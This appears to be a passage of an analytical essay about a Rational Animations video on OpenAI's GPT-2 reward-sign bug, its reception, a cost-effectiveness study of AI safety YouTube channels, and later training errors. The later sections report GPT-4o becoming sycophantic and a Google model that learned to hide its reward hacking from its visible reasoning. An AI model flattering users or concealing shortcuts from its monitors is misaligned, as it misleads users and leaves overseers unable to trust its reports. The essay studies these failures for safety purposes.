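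None of these posts gives a view count, so there is no basis for calling the video viral. OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*, an AI-generated report from August 2026, lists 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views across 118 videos for the channel. Even if those totals are right, they don't show how many views this video received. The average would be about 290,000 views per video, but one video about Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, accounts for 5.5 million of the total.

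### What viewers made of it

One LessWrong commenter read the YouTube comments and called the video a "major messaging miss", arguing that people wouldn't take away the intended message. The channel replied that the comments looked acceptable, but admitted that worse ones on its earlier videos might have lowered its standards. It said that some viewers were pursuing their own grievances but hadn't necessarily misunderstood, and that most other comments ranged from jokes to reasonable points. It listed the three most popular comments as examples. Neither side had strong evidence, since few viewers write comments and a popular comment may just be funny.

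A thread on Lemmy, a network of discussion sites similar to Reddit, gives the critic some support. The user mozz posted the video there to show why AI safety matters. Four of the eight other participants gave advice on finding or running a language model, mostly for erotic writing. Mozz complained that this had apparently become the takeaway.

Another participant said that only businesses and parents really worry about an AI being too lewd, and that for everyone else it's probably a plus. Mozz agreed that the world wouldn't end if ChatGPT talked about sex, but argued that building a capable system is much easier than building one that reliably does what its developers want, and that keeping a model off a particular subject is good practice for the harder task. Mozz's reading of the accident is the better one. It doesn't depend much on whether explicit text is bad, because the labelers' instructions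 ruled such text out and the model wrote nothing else. The video obscures this point by calling the model "evil", which invites viewers to argue about whether it was.

A LessWrong commenter objected that the only actual harm was some annoyed content moderators. The commenter added sarcastically that exposing the public to the model would have scandalized a few people, which would of course be far worse than a mining accident that killed some workers. Miles concedes most of this in the script, where he says that the only immediate consequence was a lewd model that was soon shut down, and that "there are far worse things an AI could maximize".

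The title also drew complaints. One Lemmy user called it clickbait, then softened on learning that Miles was involved, and decided that the video was educational material in disguise. Mozz had reacted in the same way and guessed that Miles had turned to sex, cute animation and a provocative title because plain explanations hadn't reached enough people. (Mozz also thought the channel belonged to Miles, who only narrated the video.)

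The video's main defender on LessWrong argued that it makes misalignment believable by connecting theory to a real event. Many viewers would make the connection to catastrophic risk themselves, the defender wrote, because other videos already cover it. The defender also thought the channel was very good at interesting the "average" nerd but probably too dense for a mainstream audience.

That defense depends on the story being true. Its central facts are true, but the embellishments spread with them. The automatic summary on the EA Forum lists the feedback loop between labelers and model as fact, although OpenAI never described one. It also presents a coding error as an example of how hard it is to specify human values.

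### What the channel's audience is worth

In September 2025, Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to compare AI safety channels on YouTube by what they achieved per dollar. GiveWell is an organization that does this for charities. Chen explains in the newsletter version, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, that the funding platform Manifund had supported several video projects and he wanted better estimates of their impact. The study covers whole channels, so it offers only indirect evidence about the GPT-2 video. Its unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

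views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

where

- Qa is the value of the audience, with 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population
- Qf is how well the video conveys an important message, with 1 for an average video on Miles's own channel
- Qm is how far the evaluator agrees with the message, from −1 to 1.

Abramovitch divided the result by the channel's costs minus any revenue. Where creators sent no data, he assumed viewers watched 33% of each video, so a million views of a ten-minute video would count as 3.3 million viewer minutes before he applied the three quality factors.

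Abramovitch first used public grants to estimate Rational Animations' funding at about $3.5 million. The channel told him the true figure was $4,395,132, more than all the other channels in the study had spent combined. It ranked eighth in quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. One commenter noted that it had the most views and blamed its ranking on the audience weight, which was 4 for Rational Animations and 12 for Miles's own channel. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone mentioned Miles first, but he admitted that his sample leaned toward San Francisco and AI safety circles.

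The channel also came eighth without any quality adjustments, so the weight doesn't explain its low rank. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, ranked ten channels by views per dollar instead and put it ninth. Its animation is expensive, which counts against it in every version of the ranking.

A more basic objection is that minutes watched don't show what anyone learned. A commenter who makes interactive training videos pointed out that YouTube has no data on whether viewers understood a video, changed their minds or did anything differently. Another compared counting minutes to counting bed nets handed out instead of cases of malaria prevented.

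Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, proposed counting what viewers do. Trazzi, who had disputed the study's scores for his own channels, gave the example of a video that Siliconversations, a small channel, made with the campaign group ControlAI. It asked viewers to email their political representatives about AI. The video had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, a rate of at least 2.5%. Rational Animations also made a video with ControlAI, which had 1.4 million views, but after talking to people at both organizations, Trazzi believed it had produced far fewer emails. He attributed the difference to Siliconversations spending its whole video on the request.

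This measure can't settle the argument about the GPT-2 video either, because that video is meant to leave viewers with a story, not to prompt a particular action. Surveying viewers before and after they watch would be more useful. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about AI risk, described such surveys in a comment on the study. On average, 22% of people changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing the group's media work and still held the new view later. In a similar survey, viewers of the GPT-2 video could say what they thought had gone wrong and whether it could happen to a system that mattered.

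### A mistake that reached the public

Miles ended by asking what would happen if a faulty model were out in the world, or if the mistake were harder to spot. Later training errors at OpenAI and Google partly show what happens in such cases, although neither involved a flipped sign.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version became noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered people but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

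OpenAI trains such models on several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also aimed to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings can favor agreeable answers, which probably increased the shift toward sycophancy.

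A simplified version with two signals shows how this can happen with every sign correct. Suppose the total reward is

R = m + w·t

where m is the main signal, t is the score from users' ratings and w is its weight. A user asks about a weak business plan. The honest answer scores 1 point higher than the flattering one on m, and the flattering answer scores 2 points higher on t. Training favors honesty as long as 2w is less than 1, so it does so at any weight below 0.5. Two changes that each had the effect of adding 0.3 to w would pass if OpenAI tested them separately, but together they would raise it to 0.6 and tip the model into flattery. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI did report that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

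OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. That test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was judging the model by the kind of feedback it had just trained the model to get. The summarization models in the 2019 paper had a similar flaw, since labelers preferred the copied summaries that the researchers disliked.

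Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good test results and launched anyway, which it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company saw that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the measurements looked good. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who had found the company's first explanation "relatively thin", welcomed the longer one in a blog post of the same title. He compared it to a good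 report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug".

### A mistake that was harder to spot

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training error at Google. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how a model reached its result. In one training run, Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to this reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

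Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking, a form of specification gaming. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any model Google released. Words related to hacking appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common over the same period.

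Those figures show how misleading the reasoning had become. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the cheating got worse.

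A model can avoid a penalty on what it writes either by not cheating or by not mentioning the cheating. If cheating still earns a better score, training will favor not mentioning it, which is likely what happened here. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from the grader's view, the model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate. One comparison on a small run isn't conclusive, but it supports Google's explanation that pressure on the reasoning led the model to stop mentioning its hacks. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

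### Who could have stopped each one

The Google error was an accident in the training set-up, like OpenAI's 2019 bug. OpenAI chose the rewards for the GPT-4o update deliberately, and they turned out badly, so the update fits the video's definition of outer misalignment better than the GPT-2 bug does.

The three errors also differed in how easily people could see them. The faulty GPT-2's output was obviously wrong, but the labelers could not stop the run and the researchers were asleep. With GPT-4o, a single flattering reply might have passed for a kind one, and the problem became clear only across many conversations. OpenAI's managers had heard the testers' doubts and could have held the update back. OpenAI later promised to block launches over such doubts, which is similar to the stop cord that the 2019 paper recommended, except that managers still decide whether to block a launch.

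A cord for stopping training would have done little for Google's run. Someone reading the model's reasoning would have seen fewer mentions of cheating as training went on, and so had less reason to stop it. To catch the error, they would have had to check the solutions instead of the reasoning.
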